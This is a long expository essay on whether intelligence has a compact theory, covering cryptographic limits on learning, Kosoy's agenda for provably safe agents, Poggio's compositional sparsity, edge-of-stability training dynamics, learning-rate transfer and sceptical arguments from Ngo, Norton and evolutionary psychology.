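A class of rules may need few examples to learn, yet finding the right rule may take too long. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed this in 1989 with an argument from cryptography. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting her own messages and pairing each result with the original. A fast learning algorithm that used these examples to decrypt new messages even slightly better than chance would break the code. Kearns and Valiant constructed decryption rules that can be written as fairly small logical formulas and simple finite-state machines. No fast algorithm can learn those classes unless there is also a fast way to solve problems such as factoring large numbers.

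Pseudorandom functions, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s, show the gap between data and computation more plainly. A secret key of, say, 128 bits picks one function from a family. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no fast procedure can distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses. Predicting new outputs better than chance would distinguish them, so no fast learner can do it. Yet there are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the PAC bound is just 1,867 examples. Solomonoff's learner would also succeed after few examples, because a short program and the key describe the function completely. The examples contain all the necessary information, but trying the keys one at a time would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, and nobody knows a much faster method for a well-designed family.

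*Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) gives the general form of the result. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then no fast learner can learn every circuit of moderate size, however it represents its hypotheses. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them, and decades of attempts to break it have not refuted the assumption.

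Parity is an example that does not depend on encrypted data. A stairway light that any of several switches can turn on or off follows a parity rule, because it is lit when an odd number of those switches are on. Suppose only ten of the 100 switches on a panel control the light. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the ten, which gives a PAC bound of about 702 examples. If the data are free of errors, school algebra finds the ten quickly. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown for each switch, and about 110 random examples nearly always determine all 100 unknowns. But if even a small share of the examples are wrong, this method fails, because it adds equations and the errors accumulate. Nobody knows a fast method for the noisy problem in general.

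Kearns later defined a type of learner that can only ask for averages over its data. He called these requests *statistical queries*. Such a learner might ask how often the lamp is lit when switch 3 is on. Many standard methods work this way and tolerate noise well as a result. Neural network training comes close, since each adjustment depends on an average over a batch of examples. These learners fail on parity even when the data contain no errors. If all settings are equally likely, the lamp is lit half the time whether switch 3 is on or off, and the same is true for every combination of nine relevant switches. Only a query about all ten reveals anything. If the learner can measure each average only to within 0.01, any single query can rule out at most about 10,000 of the candidates, so eliminating all but one takes more than a billion queries.

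In one formal setting, the standard axioms of mathematics can't decide whether learning is possible. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, consider a website that must pick a finite group of visitors covering nearly as much of its future traffic as any finite group could. The population of possible visitors is infinite, with one for each point on a line. Whether a learner can do this from samples depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the points on a line, which the axioms leave open. So no single quantity like the VC dimension can settle every learning problem. The result has little bearing on real machines, because it needs an infinite population and counts any mathematical function as a learner, even one that no computer could run.

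The cryptographic results matter much more for the general question. They are derived without data, apart from the assumption that one-way functions exist, and they rule out a fast learner that can learn everything a fast program can compute. But they are worst-case results. A learner that fails on ciphers may do very well on faces and sentences, and the theorems don't describe what faces and sentences have in common.

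### Kosoy's search for a tractable prior

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023) sets out to extend learning theory from prediction to agents that act. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, partly so that researchers can prove that a given design is safe. Such a proof would still depend on assumptions that people have to check against physics, biology and other sciences. Kosoy argues that theory is needed because experiments alone give little reason to trust a result in new domains or at larger scales. Combined with experiments, a theory could help even if it can't produce any numbers, just as the concepts of heat and work help an engineer who isn't calculating anything.

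Kosoy starts from AIXI and lists what has to change, beginning with computation. Limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior makes the agent computable, but it usually remains far too slow. Researchers do have efficient methods for *Markov decision processes* with few states. In these environments, the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Kosoy objects that the priors known to be tractable exclude irreversible mistakes, usually contain no preference for simple hypotheses, and are too limited to describe the real world in any detail. If irreversible mistakes are allowed, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that almost every expert considers intractable.

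She needs a prior that is rich, favours simplicity and still allows fast learning. Her recent work on "frugal compositional languages" is part of the search for one. A project proposed on the funding site Manifund would build on that work by finding a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute and which doesn't rank individual hypotheses properly. The applicant thinks the project is most likely to fail because it doesn't find the right abstractions soon enough. The desired prior is therefore still a goal, and the cryptographic results mean it can't both cover every efficiently computable environment and permit fast learning, because some of those environments contain pseudorandom functions.

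Acting also creates difficulties that have nothing to do with computing power. Kosoy gives the example of an agent at a terminal that gives a reward only for the right password. The agent enters one bit at a time and starts again after a wrong password. A password of 40 bits adds only about 40 bits to the description of the environment, and the agent is never more than 79 steps away from the reward, because it needs at most 39 steps to finish a wrong attempt and 40 to enter the right password. But on average it needs about 550 billion attempts. At one attempt per second, that takes more than 17,000 years, and a faster processor doesn't help. A predictor that watched somebody else type the password would lose at most about 40 bits. So no guarantee for agents can depend only on the complexity of the environment and the distance between its states.

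Another problem Kosoy raises is that the real world contains the agent and other agents of similar ability, so it is too complicated to be one of the agent's own hypotheses. If Alice tries to simulate Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ends. Learning theorists call a problem *nonrealisable* when the real world is not among the agent's hypotheses. They understand such problems well for prediction but much less well for action. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe the world only in part and has the agent prepare for the worst case that fits the description.

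Kosoy offers one piece of evidence that good guarantees exist. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets, which suggests that some general property makes learning work in unfamiliar environments. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people design programming languages and engineering methods to suit the abilities they already have. Kosoy is optimistic and reports no obstacle that casts doubt on the whole programme, but she says most of the work is still to be done.

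### Poggio's argument from efficient computation

Tomaso Poggio of MIT thinks the limits on computation have a more specific consequence. In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), he calls two principles "logical inevitabilities", derived from the foundations of computation and physics. The first is *sparse compositionality*. A function of d inputs has this property if it is a composition of small functions that each depend on only a few inputs, and if the number of small functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d. For example, one can compute the product of eight numbers with seven two-input functions, by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and then the last two results.

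The property matters because of the *curse of dimensionality*, the exponential growth in the resources a problem requires as its number of inputs rises. Danhofer and colleagues, who include Poggio, cite a theorem about how many parameters a neural network needs to approximate a function with this property to within ε. For a function with d inputs, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that copies the function's structure needs about dε⁻². With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters for the first network and 800 for the second, ignoring constants.

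The new claim is that every efficiently computable function has this structure. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, derives this from a Turing machine that computes the function in T steps, with the number of input and output bits fixed. Each row of a grid shows the machine's tape after one step, with later steps below. The machine changes only the cell it is reading, so each cell depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above. A computation of 1,000 steps reaches at most about 1,000 cells, so its grid has about a million entries, each computed by a small function. Each function breaks down into logic gates with at most three inputs, and the gates and the wires between them form a compositionally sparse structure. Replacing each gate with a tiny network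 that computes the same thing turns this structure into a neural network.

The derivation follows a standard argument in computer science, but its conclusion is very close to its premise. An efficient computation is a moderate number of small steps, so any function that has one must break down into a moderate number of small functions. In his lectures, Poggio lists small circuits among the theorem's consequences and labels that item "tautological". In an earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), Poggio and colleagues had already observed that all computable functions are compositional in a broad sense, and warned that this doesn't guarantee good approximation by deep networks. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by fixing the precision first and then copying the circuit gate by gate.

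The theorem assumes, but does not show, that the functions people want to learn are efficiently computable. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) expresses doubt that the averages forecasters estimate in practice are compositionally sparse. It also quotes an earlier conjecture by Poggio and his colleagues that the compositional structure of many computations on images may come from the wiring of the human cortex and the way people describe what they see, which would make the structure partly a fact about people. A "moderate number" of small functions can also be very large. For example, if the number is the cube of the number of inputs, 1,000 inputs require a billion functions.

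Efficient computability would make the world learnable in terms of data. Almost no functions of 100 switches have small circuits. A circuit of a million three-input gates can take at most about 10 to the power 20.4 million forms, far fewer than the number of functions of 100 switches. The PAC bound for this class is about 940 million examples, which is large but far below the 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) possible settings of the switches.

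Compositional sparsity does not by itself make a function learnable in a reasonable time. Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so by Poggio's theorem they are compositionally sparse and a deep network of moderate size can represent them. But if one-way functions exist, no fast method can train that network from examples of inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, writing that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. A few months later, Poggio ended his derivation by claiming that efficient computability leads to efficient optimisation "as well", through a hierarchical search over a structure of polynomial size. Under the same assumption, this can't be right in general, because such a search would break every pseudorandom function. Any one circuit has a moderate number of gates, but a learner that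 doesn't know the circuit has to search among exponentially many possible circuits.

Extra information makes learning feasible in many cases. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a learner can succeed if it has training data for each of the small functions separately. They connect this with Eran Malach's theorem that even a simple next-word predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from a suitable data set, one that contains the intermediate steps of the computation. For parity, suppose that the examples record a running result after each of the 100 switches. At each switch, the learner needs to find out only whether the result flips when that switch is on, which takes a few examples. It then has 100 trivial problems to solve instead of a search among 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. For the same reason, publishing the intermediate values of a cipher would reveal the key.

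Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models benefit from writing out their reasoning for this reason, and that ordinary text is good training data because it contains many intermediate results. They cite a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model forms an internal representation of Texas before it produces "Austin". The example shows that a trained network can break a problem into steps, but not how the network learned to do so or how much help it needed from the data.

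Some functions contain simpler parts that help a learner find the rest. In a *staircase* function, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with each x equal to 1 or −1, each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. A learner can find x₁ from simple averages, use it to find x₂, and so on. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that a form of gradient descent learns such functions in polynomial time on specially designed networks. The last term alone is a parity, and a parity of many variables has no simpler terms for the learner to find first.

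Poggio's second principle, *genericity*, is meant to explain why real problems look more like staircases. He argues that the choice of a coordinate system's origin is arbitrary, so a function that people can learn should remain learnable when the origin moves. Moving the origin gives each variable in a parity an effect that an average can detect. Written with values of 1 and −1, a parity of ten variables is the product x₁x₂…x₁₀. If each variable shifts by a, the product becomes (x₁ + a)(x₂ + a)…(x₁₀ + a), which expands to include a term a⁹x₁ and similar terms for the other variables. These effects are small, however, since a⁹ is only about 0.002 when a is one half.

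The argument is reasonable for temperatures and distances, where the zero point is a convention. It is weaker for switches, codes and logical statements, whose values are not arbitrary. So genericity is an assumption about which problems are worth learning, and calling it a logical inevitability goes too far. The lectures are a draft that Poggio says contains errors, and a later chapter calls genericity a conjecture and lists the "missing ingredients" of a proof.

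### What the user has to supply

All the positive results in this theory are relative to a hypothesis class that somebody chose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is appropriate. Given a class and enough data, empirical risk minimisation comes close to the best rule in the class, while a method that chooses the rule with the *most* errors on the data comes equally close to the worst. They argue that it would be strange to call the two methods equally justified. Cross-validation has a similar defence. When a scientist compares k methods on m examples and holds back half of them for testing, the expected error rate of the method that tests best exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln k / m). With 1,000 methods and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. Choosing the method that tests worst, as in Wolpert's example, leads just as reliably to the worst method.

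This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because a learner can come close to the best rule in its class and still predict badly if that rule is bad. Suppose the 20-switch panel follows a parity rule over ten switches and the learner considers only conjunctions. Every conjunction is wrong about half the time, so with 4,400 examples the learner will satisfy its guarantee and still do no better than a coin flip. Sterkenburg distinguishes the gap between the chosen rule and the best rule in the class, which the theorems control, from the error of the best rule itself, which they don't. Enlarging the class may reduce the best rule's error, but controlling the gap then takes more data.

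So we need experience to tell whether the class contains a good rule, and whether new cases will come from the same source as the training data, as every bound above assumes. Even where both assumptions hold, the bounds are often pessimistic, as Sterkenburg notes, because they have to cover every possible source. Experiments as early as 1992 found that learners could manage with far fewer examples. The guarantees also cover only how often the method will succeed, as judged before any data arrive, so they can't establish whether the particular rule it has returned is one of the successes.

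The choice of class needs a justification too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect that justifying each assumption by another will fairly soon lead beyond machine learning to Hume's general problem of induction, which engineers don't have to solve. Their account suits a statistician who can state her assumptions and explain where they came from. It fits deep learning less well because, as they acknowledge, the method is difficult to separate from the model. An engineer chooses a network's layout and training procedure, but researchers still have to find out which functions the network favours among the many it can represent.

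## The case for an experimental science of learning systems

Researchers usually find out which functions a network favours by training it and measuring the result. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these measurements are starting to form a theory. They expect a "mechanics" of training, with equations for how a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) change, much as classical mechanics has equations for how bodies move. Researchers would find and check these equations by experiment.

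Their reason is partly historical. Theorists first asked which functions a simple model can represent, and later when a learner can generalise from a finite sample. They answered with proofs about what is possible, such as the PAC bounds, and these proofs suited simple models. Deep networks then trained and generalised better than the proofs guaranteed, so theorists had something to explain, as physicists do when a measurement disagrees with a prediction. Networks are also unusually easy to study, because their designers wrote the rule that changes the weights and anyone running the program can record every weight at every step. They are still difficult to understand because billions of weights affect one another.

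Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from the training rule, make numerical predictions that simple experiments can test, and cover training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be simple, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of large ones. This is a drawback for someone like Kosoy, who wants proofs that a design is safe, because a prediction about typical networks doesn't rule out an unsafe exception.

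A network with only two weights illustrates the method. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should make the product u = ab equal to a target s. If both weights start small and equal, and the training steps are tiny, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). Starting from 0.001, u reaches half its target in 3.45 units of time when s is 1, but in 1.04 units when s is 4. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for much larger linear networks of this kind, under special starting conditions, and found that these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first.

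### The edge of stability

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves each weight downhill on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The distance moved is the slope times a step size η, also called the learning rate. On a parabola with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. With η at 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far away as when it started. The weight moves further away with each step whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here. A network's loss curves differently in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is called its *sharpness*. Standard theory therefore recommends a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below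 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained eleven kinds of network on 5,000 small images, and others on text and artificial data, using all the data at every step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached the limit of 2/η, where η is the step size. They call this rise progressive sharpening. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss jumped, as the theory predicts. But the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss continued to fall over the long run. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new limit, which shows that the step size had been limiting it.

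Training that avoids this regime is very slow. When a version of VGG, a standard image network, was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The two-weight network shows why training can recover after the sharpness exceeds the stability threshold. If the target product is 1, any pair of weights with that product is a perfect solution. The sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 16 for (4, ¼). With a step size of 0.5, the stability threshold is 4. If training starts at a = 2.2 and b = 0.4, the sharpness is about 5, and the product swings from 0.88 to 1.18, 0.71 and 1.42. After six steps, the error has grown from 0.12 to 1.03. But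 each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where η is the step size and e is the current error, so large swings make the two weights more equal and reduce the sharpness. By the eleventh step, the sharpness is below 3 and the error is about 0.02.

Alex Damian and colleagues found the general version of this feedback. An oscillation of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S points in the direction that increases the sharpness S fastest. Each step then moves downhill on the sharpness as well as on the loss. The two-weight network settles because nothing pushes its sharpness back up. In larger networks, progressive sharpening pushes it back up, and the two effects balance when the sharpness is near 2/η.

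Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this balance to calculate how large the oscillations must be on average:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

Here σ² is the average of x², L is the loss, and the term in angle brackets measures how quickly moving downhill on the loss would raise the sharpness. This gives an equation for the smoothed path of the weights. In tests on six kinds of small network, the equation generally predicted the path, the loss curve and the size of the oscillations accurately. It was less accurate with large step sizes, with networks whose functions have sharp corners, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

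Most of this explanation is calculus, and a theorist could have worked it out without training a network. But nobody has derived progressive sharpening for realistic networks, and without it training would never reach the edge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that sharpening occurs only when the sharpness starts below the level at which it stabilises and the learning rate lets it rise. Researchers therefore have a conditional theory: if the sharpness tends to rise, it will stop near 2/η.

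Some of the 2021 experiments used random numbers as data, so they provide no evidence about the outside world. Each was a long calculation, and its result is a mathematical fact that somebody found by running a program instead of proving a theorem. A theory can therefore depend on experiments while depending little on real-world data.

Engineers almost always train on small random batches rather than all the data at once. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness doesn't settle at any predictable value when training this way. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano later found that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient does settle, at 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation of why the ordinary sharpness stays lower.

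Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found progressive sharpening in language models with up to 7 billion weights. They used a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute, based on the smallest step that raises the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models with up to 787 million weights and found that most training happens at the edge of stability, but not when the learning rate is very small or the batches are below a certain size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, found that a generalised sharpness also levels off with Muon, a newer training method, though other parts of the original account didn't carry over.

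The results of Cai and colleagues are the best answer to the possible objection that researchers keep redefining sharpness until something levels off. Under their definition, sharpness could have failed to level off, and they identified the conditions in which the effect disappears.

The edge of stability doesn't explain generalisation. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function and make the same errors on new cases, yet the second is eight times as sharp. Kalra and colleagues note that flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

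### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, and trying out many values on a very large model takes a lot of compute. The theory of learning-rate transfer solves much of this problem. Theorists started with networks of infinite width and tested the predictions afterwards, whereas with the edge of stability, the experiments came first.

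A neuron in a layer of width n receives signals of size about 1 from n other neurons, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Engineers start with random weights of about 1/√n, half of them negative, so the weighted signals mostly cancel and the total is about 1 at any width. The changes made in training don't cancel, because each weight moves in the direction that helps with the same examples. If a step changes every weight by 0.001, the total changes by about 1 when n is 1,000 and by about 10 when n is 10,000. For methods such as Adam, which move each weight by roughly the learning rate, the rate for these weights should therefore be inversely proportional to width. A team that finds 0.002 best at a width of 256 should use 0.000125 at a width of 4,096.

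Greg Yang and colleagues developed the full theory, in which each such setting has the form η₀ × nᶜ. Researchers derive the exponent c for each type of layer mathematically and find η₀ through experiments on a small network. Simon and colleagues explain that if the exponents neither make training unstable nor prevent learning, the network behaves in one of two ways. In the "lazy" kind of behaviour, each weight hardly moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, and the network's internal features stay as they were at the start. In the "rich" kind, the features change to suit the data.

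Changing the output scale can produce the same contrast in a small network. In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three neurons. With its output multiplied by 30, its weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With its output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons.

The exponents that give the largest changes in features are called the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. Yang and colleagues trained language models of various widths in 2022. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, but with µP it stayed nearly constant.

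The argument about sums doesn't depend on what the data contain, which helps explain why it works for images as well as text. For the same reason, it can't predict what a network will learn. Strictly, it applies only in the limit of infinite width. Real networks have finite width, so transfer is useful only if the best setting stabilises quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't fully explain why this happens. For depth, theorists have two candidate scalings that lead to different solutions, and it isn't clear which matters more.

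### Replies to the sceptics

Some critics argue that competent researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades and would have found one by now. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes worth explaining are recent, that the field now includes many more physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and that major sciences usually take decades. This reply explains why a theory might be late, but it would be just as plausible if no theory existed. The edge of stability is better evidence that a theory is possible, because researchers went from a precise observation to a numerical explanation within a few years. But the step size is much less central to a theory of intelligence than the problems Simon and colleagues hope to see solved in the next decade, which include predicting how fast loss falls with scale and finding which kind of complexity, if any, networks minimise.

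Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems, which are nothing like large language models. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Learning-rate transfer supports this answer, since engineers can use it on models that nobody can fully analyse. But useful theories of components may not combine into a theory of the whole. Engineers have many reliable rules that never became a single theory, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework yet covers the solvable models of nonlinear networks.

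Other sceptics say that the field needs a theory of data instead. The reply is that it needs both, which concedes much of the objection. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a description of the training process can't establish how well a network will do on new cases unless it also describes those cases. The equation for the smoothed path has this gap, because it takes the loss as given, and the loss depends on all the training data. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the loss as a black box and that their theory doesn't explain how lower sharpness affects learning.

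Simon and colleagues also answer people who care only about a model's overall behaviour, comparing their own approach to physics, the study of capabilities and goals to psychology, and *mechanistic interpretability* to the biology in between. Interpretability researchers have found many features and circuits that produce particular behaviours in trained networks, but their results are mostly qualitative and need human judgement. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, is closer to physics. It builds on the fact that many settings of the weights can be equally good, as with all the pairs whose product is 1. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε decreases, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ. For two weights with a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ is 1. For the pairs with product 1 it is ½, so making ε 100 times smaller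 reduces the volume only tenfold. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents this coefficient as a possible way to detect when a network in training moves from one kind of solution to another, but leaves open whether it can predict changes in capability or honesty.

### Would this be a theory of intelligence?

Sharpness limits and learning rates matter only for learners that adjust their parameters by following a gradient. Solomonoff's learner and the algebraic method for parity have no step size, so even a complete mechanics of gradient descent would not describe them.

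Simon and colleagues think the principles behind artificial networks may shed light on biological intelligence, just as steam engines led to thermodynamics and work on aeroplanes helped people understand how birds fly. But thermodynamics became general because its main laws don't depend on the engine's design. The efficiency limit Sadi Carnot found in 1824, for example, applies to any heat engine. The 2/η rule, however, is specific to gradient descent, and even there it changes with the training method.

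Results about what different networks learn from the same data are better candidates. Networks with quite different designs often perform equally well, and their internal representations can be similar. If the data cause this similarity, a learner of another kind might reach the same result. But all of these networks learned by gradient descent, so comparing them can't separate the influence of the data from that of the training method. Comparisons with brains might help, though researchers still dispute how closely brains and artificial networks correspond.

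## The case against any compact theory of intelligence

Sceptics doubt that any compact theory could cover both brains and artificial networks. They see an intelligent system as a collection of adaptations to particular surroundings, so a full account of it would be nearly as long as a list of those adaptations.

Ngo doubts that intelligence has a compact theory, mainly because every intelligent system we know is messy, including human brains, animal brains and the neural networks that imitate them. People mostly reason by linking vague concepts, and nobody knows how to formalise that. He grants that people cope with many situations for which evolution did not prepare them, which suggests some general ability. But rabbits also thrived in Australia, where they did not evolve, and people don't take this as evidence that fitness has a simple formula. Ngo later wrote that the core of the dispute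 is how much we can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the systems that people will actually build.

Kosoy answered that Ngo was asking for a theory of the wrong thing. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but scientists can use planetary physics to work out which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. Similarly, mathematicians can work out how evolution depends on the environment without describing any one organism. A human brain, like Africa, is one arbitrary case among many, and a theory of intelligence would cover the whole range.

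Ngo replied that such a theory might establish that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but would not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy's counterexample was cryptography. People had used ciphers since ancient times with almost no theory, and even in the 1960s a sceptic might have called the subject too messy for theory to help. Today the security of many protocols rests on a few well-studied conjectures. The example is a good one, and it suggests that people could build intelligent systems to fit a theory. It is much weaker evidence about whether a theory will fit the systems they are building now, because cryptographers choose designs they can analyse, while engineers choose neural networks that perform well.

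Another participant in the exchange objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have found methods that take about n²·⁸ and n²·⁴ steps, and each improvement is harder to describe than the last. Kosoy saw two possibilities. Either a method that people can understand comes arbitrarily close to the best possible speed, or the descriptions provably grow without limit as the speed improves. She would count either result as a theory. But the second would imply that the best learners have no short description, which is most of what the sceptics claim.

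Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people could come to understand intelligence. They compare sceptics to the vitalists, who thought that chemistry could never explain life. Their better argument is that a bee's brain suits it to life in a hive and not to building dams, whereas more or less the same human genes produced both brains for chipping handaxes and brains that designed nuclear reactors. If people had needed a special brain area for reactors before they could build one, scientists could reasonably suspect that intelligence has no general principles. In a shorter companion piece, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably" and point out that researchers have already worked out how one small network does addition.

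A sceptic can accept the vitalism story and still doubt that a theory of intelligence will be compact, because biochemists explained life through thousands of separate mechanisms rather than a few equations. The handaxe argument rules out a separate mechanism for every task, but it doesn't show how long a description of the shared mechanism would be. Building reactors also depended on centuries of accumulated physics. Yudkowsky and Soares list the Solomonoff prior among the answers to questions about simplicity and evidence that they consider solved, which is too strong because the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine. They concede that large language models, the systems Ngo had in mind, may have no description that is both complete and short, because the same behaviour could arise in a thousand places inside the network.

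### Inferences that depend on local facts

The philosopher John Norton makes a more basic objection, which would apply to any learner. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that "All induction is local", meaning that an induction is justified by facts about its particular subject and not by its form. He compares the inference "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do" with "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do". Chemists accept the first after a few measurements, but the second is weak, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Both have the form "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's", so the bismuth inference must be good for another reason, which is that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Even this fact has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different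 melting points.

Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform kinds of thing doesn't repair it, because "uniform" then needs a definition. The rule is no longer universal if the definition mentions facts about elements and waxes, but without such facts "uniform" just means "whatever the rule works for". He thinks every general rule of induction faces this choice between being universal and working, including Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives. In *There are no universal rules for induction*, Norton (2010) argues that Bayesians can't responsibly analyse certain physical systems whose behaviour is undetermined and has no probabilities. Solomonoff's main theorem wouldn't cover such a system, since it assumes a source that gives each next bit a probability.

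Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, which on Norton's account required them to know some earlier fact. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, follows this chain of earlier facts back to the moment before anyone had any inductive knowledge. At that moment a person knows only what she has observed and what follows from it by logic, and none of this licenses a conclusion about what she hasn't observed. Kelly finds Norton's account attractive in several respects, but he doubts that it escapes Hume's problem. A traditional philosopher of induction, he writes, can agree that most induction is local and still deny that it is "local all the way down". Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, adds that Norton's local inferences must involve general principles if they are any good. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*,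 Norton admits that there is "something like a regress" but doesn't think it defeats the theory.

Learning theory can accommodate much of Norton's argument. "All samples have the same melting point" describes a hypothesis class of constant rules, and one accurate measurement is enough to identify the constant. Wax needs a larger class and therefore more data. Chemists have to find out which class suits each substance. The argument is therefore strong against deriving good inferences from mathematics alone, but weak against a conditional theory. Kelly mentions that the regress could be stopped by supposing that the earliest assumptions are innate, though Norton doesn't take this option.

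### What evolution supplies

Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection would have produced many specialised mechanisms rather than one general learner, because a general learner would have no single signal of success to follow. Helping a sibling tends to spread a person's genes, while mating with one tends to harm the offspring. These effects appear over generations, so nobody could discover them by trial and error in one lifetime. Selection could build in the right responses because it acted over many generations.

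Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over A and 7, but Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than a quarter of people get problems like this right. When the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement in return, between 65% and 80% answer correctly. They infer that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. But in 1995 Dan Sperber and colleagues got similar improvements with rules that did not involve cheating, by wording the problem so that a violation seemed relevant. A general sensitivity to relevance might explain both results.

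The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related argument to AI researchers in 2019. Spiders hunt without being taught and foals walk within hours of birth, so animals can't be learning most of their behaviour from scratch. But the human genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. It has about three billion letters, which hold two bits each, or six billion bits in total. Zador estimated that the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections and that specifying each one takes about 37 bits. The full list would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead encode rules for growing the wiring, and Zador suggested that this "genomic bottleneck" favours circuits that work in many situations.

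This is good evidence that animals start life with strong inductive biases, but weaker evidence against a compact theory, because Zador's own figures imply that short rules produce very large structures. It is unclear how short these rules are. A long novel takes up about a megabyte, so the upper limit of 750 megabytes leaves room for several hundred novels' worth of special cases.

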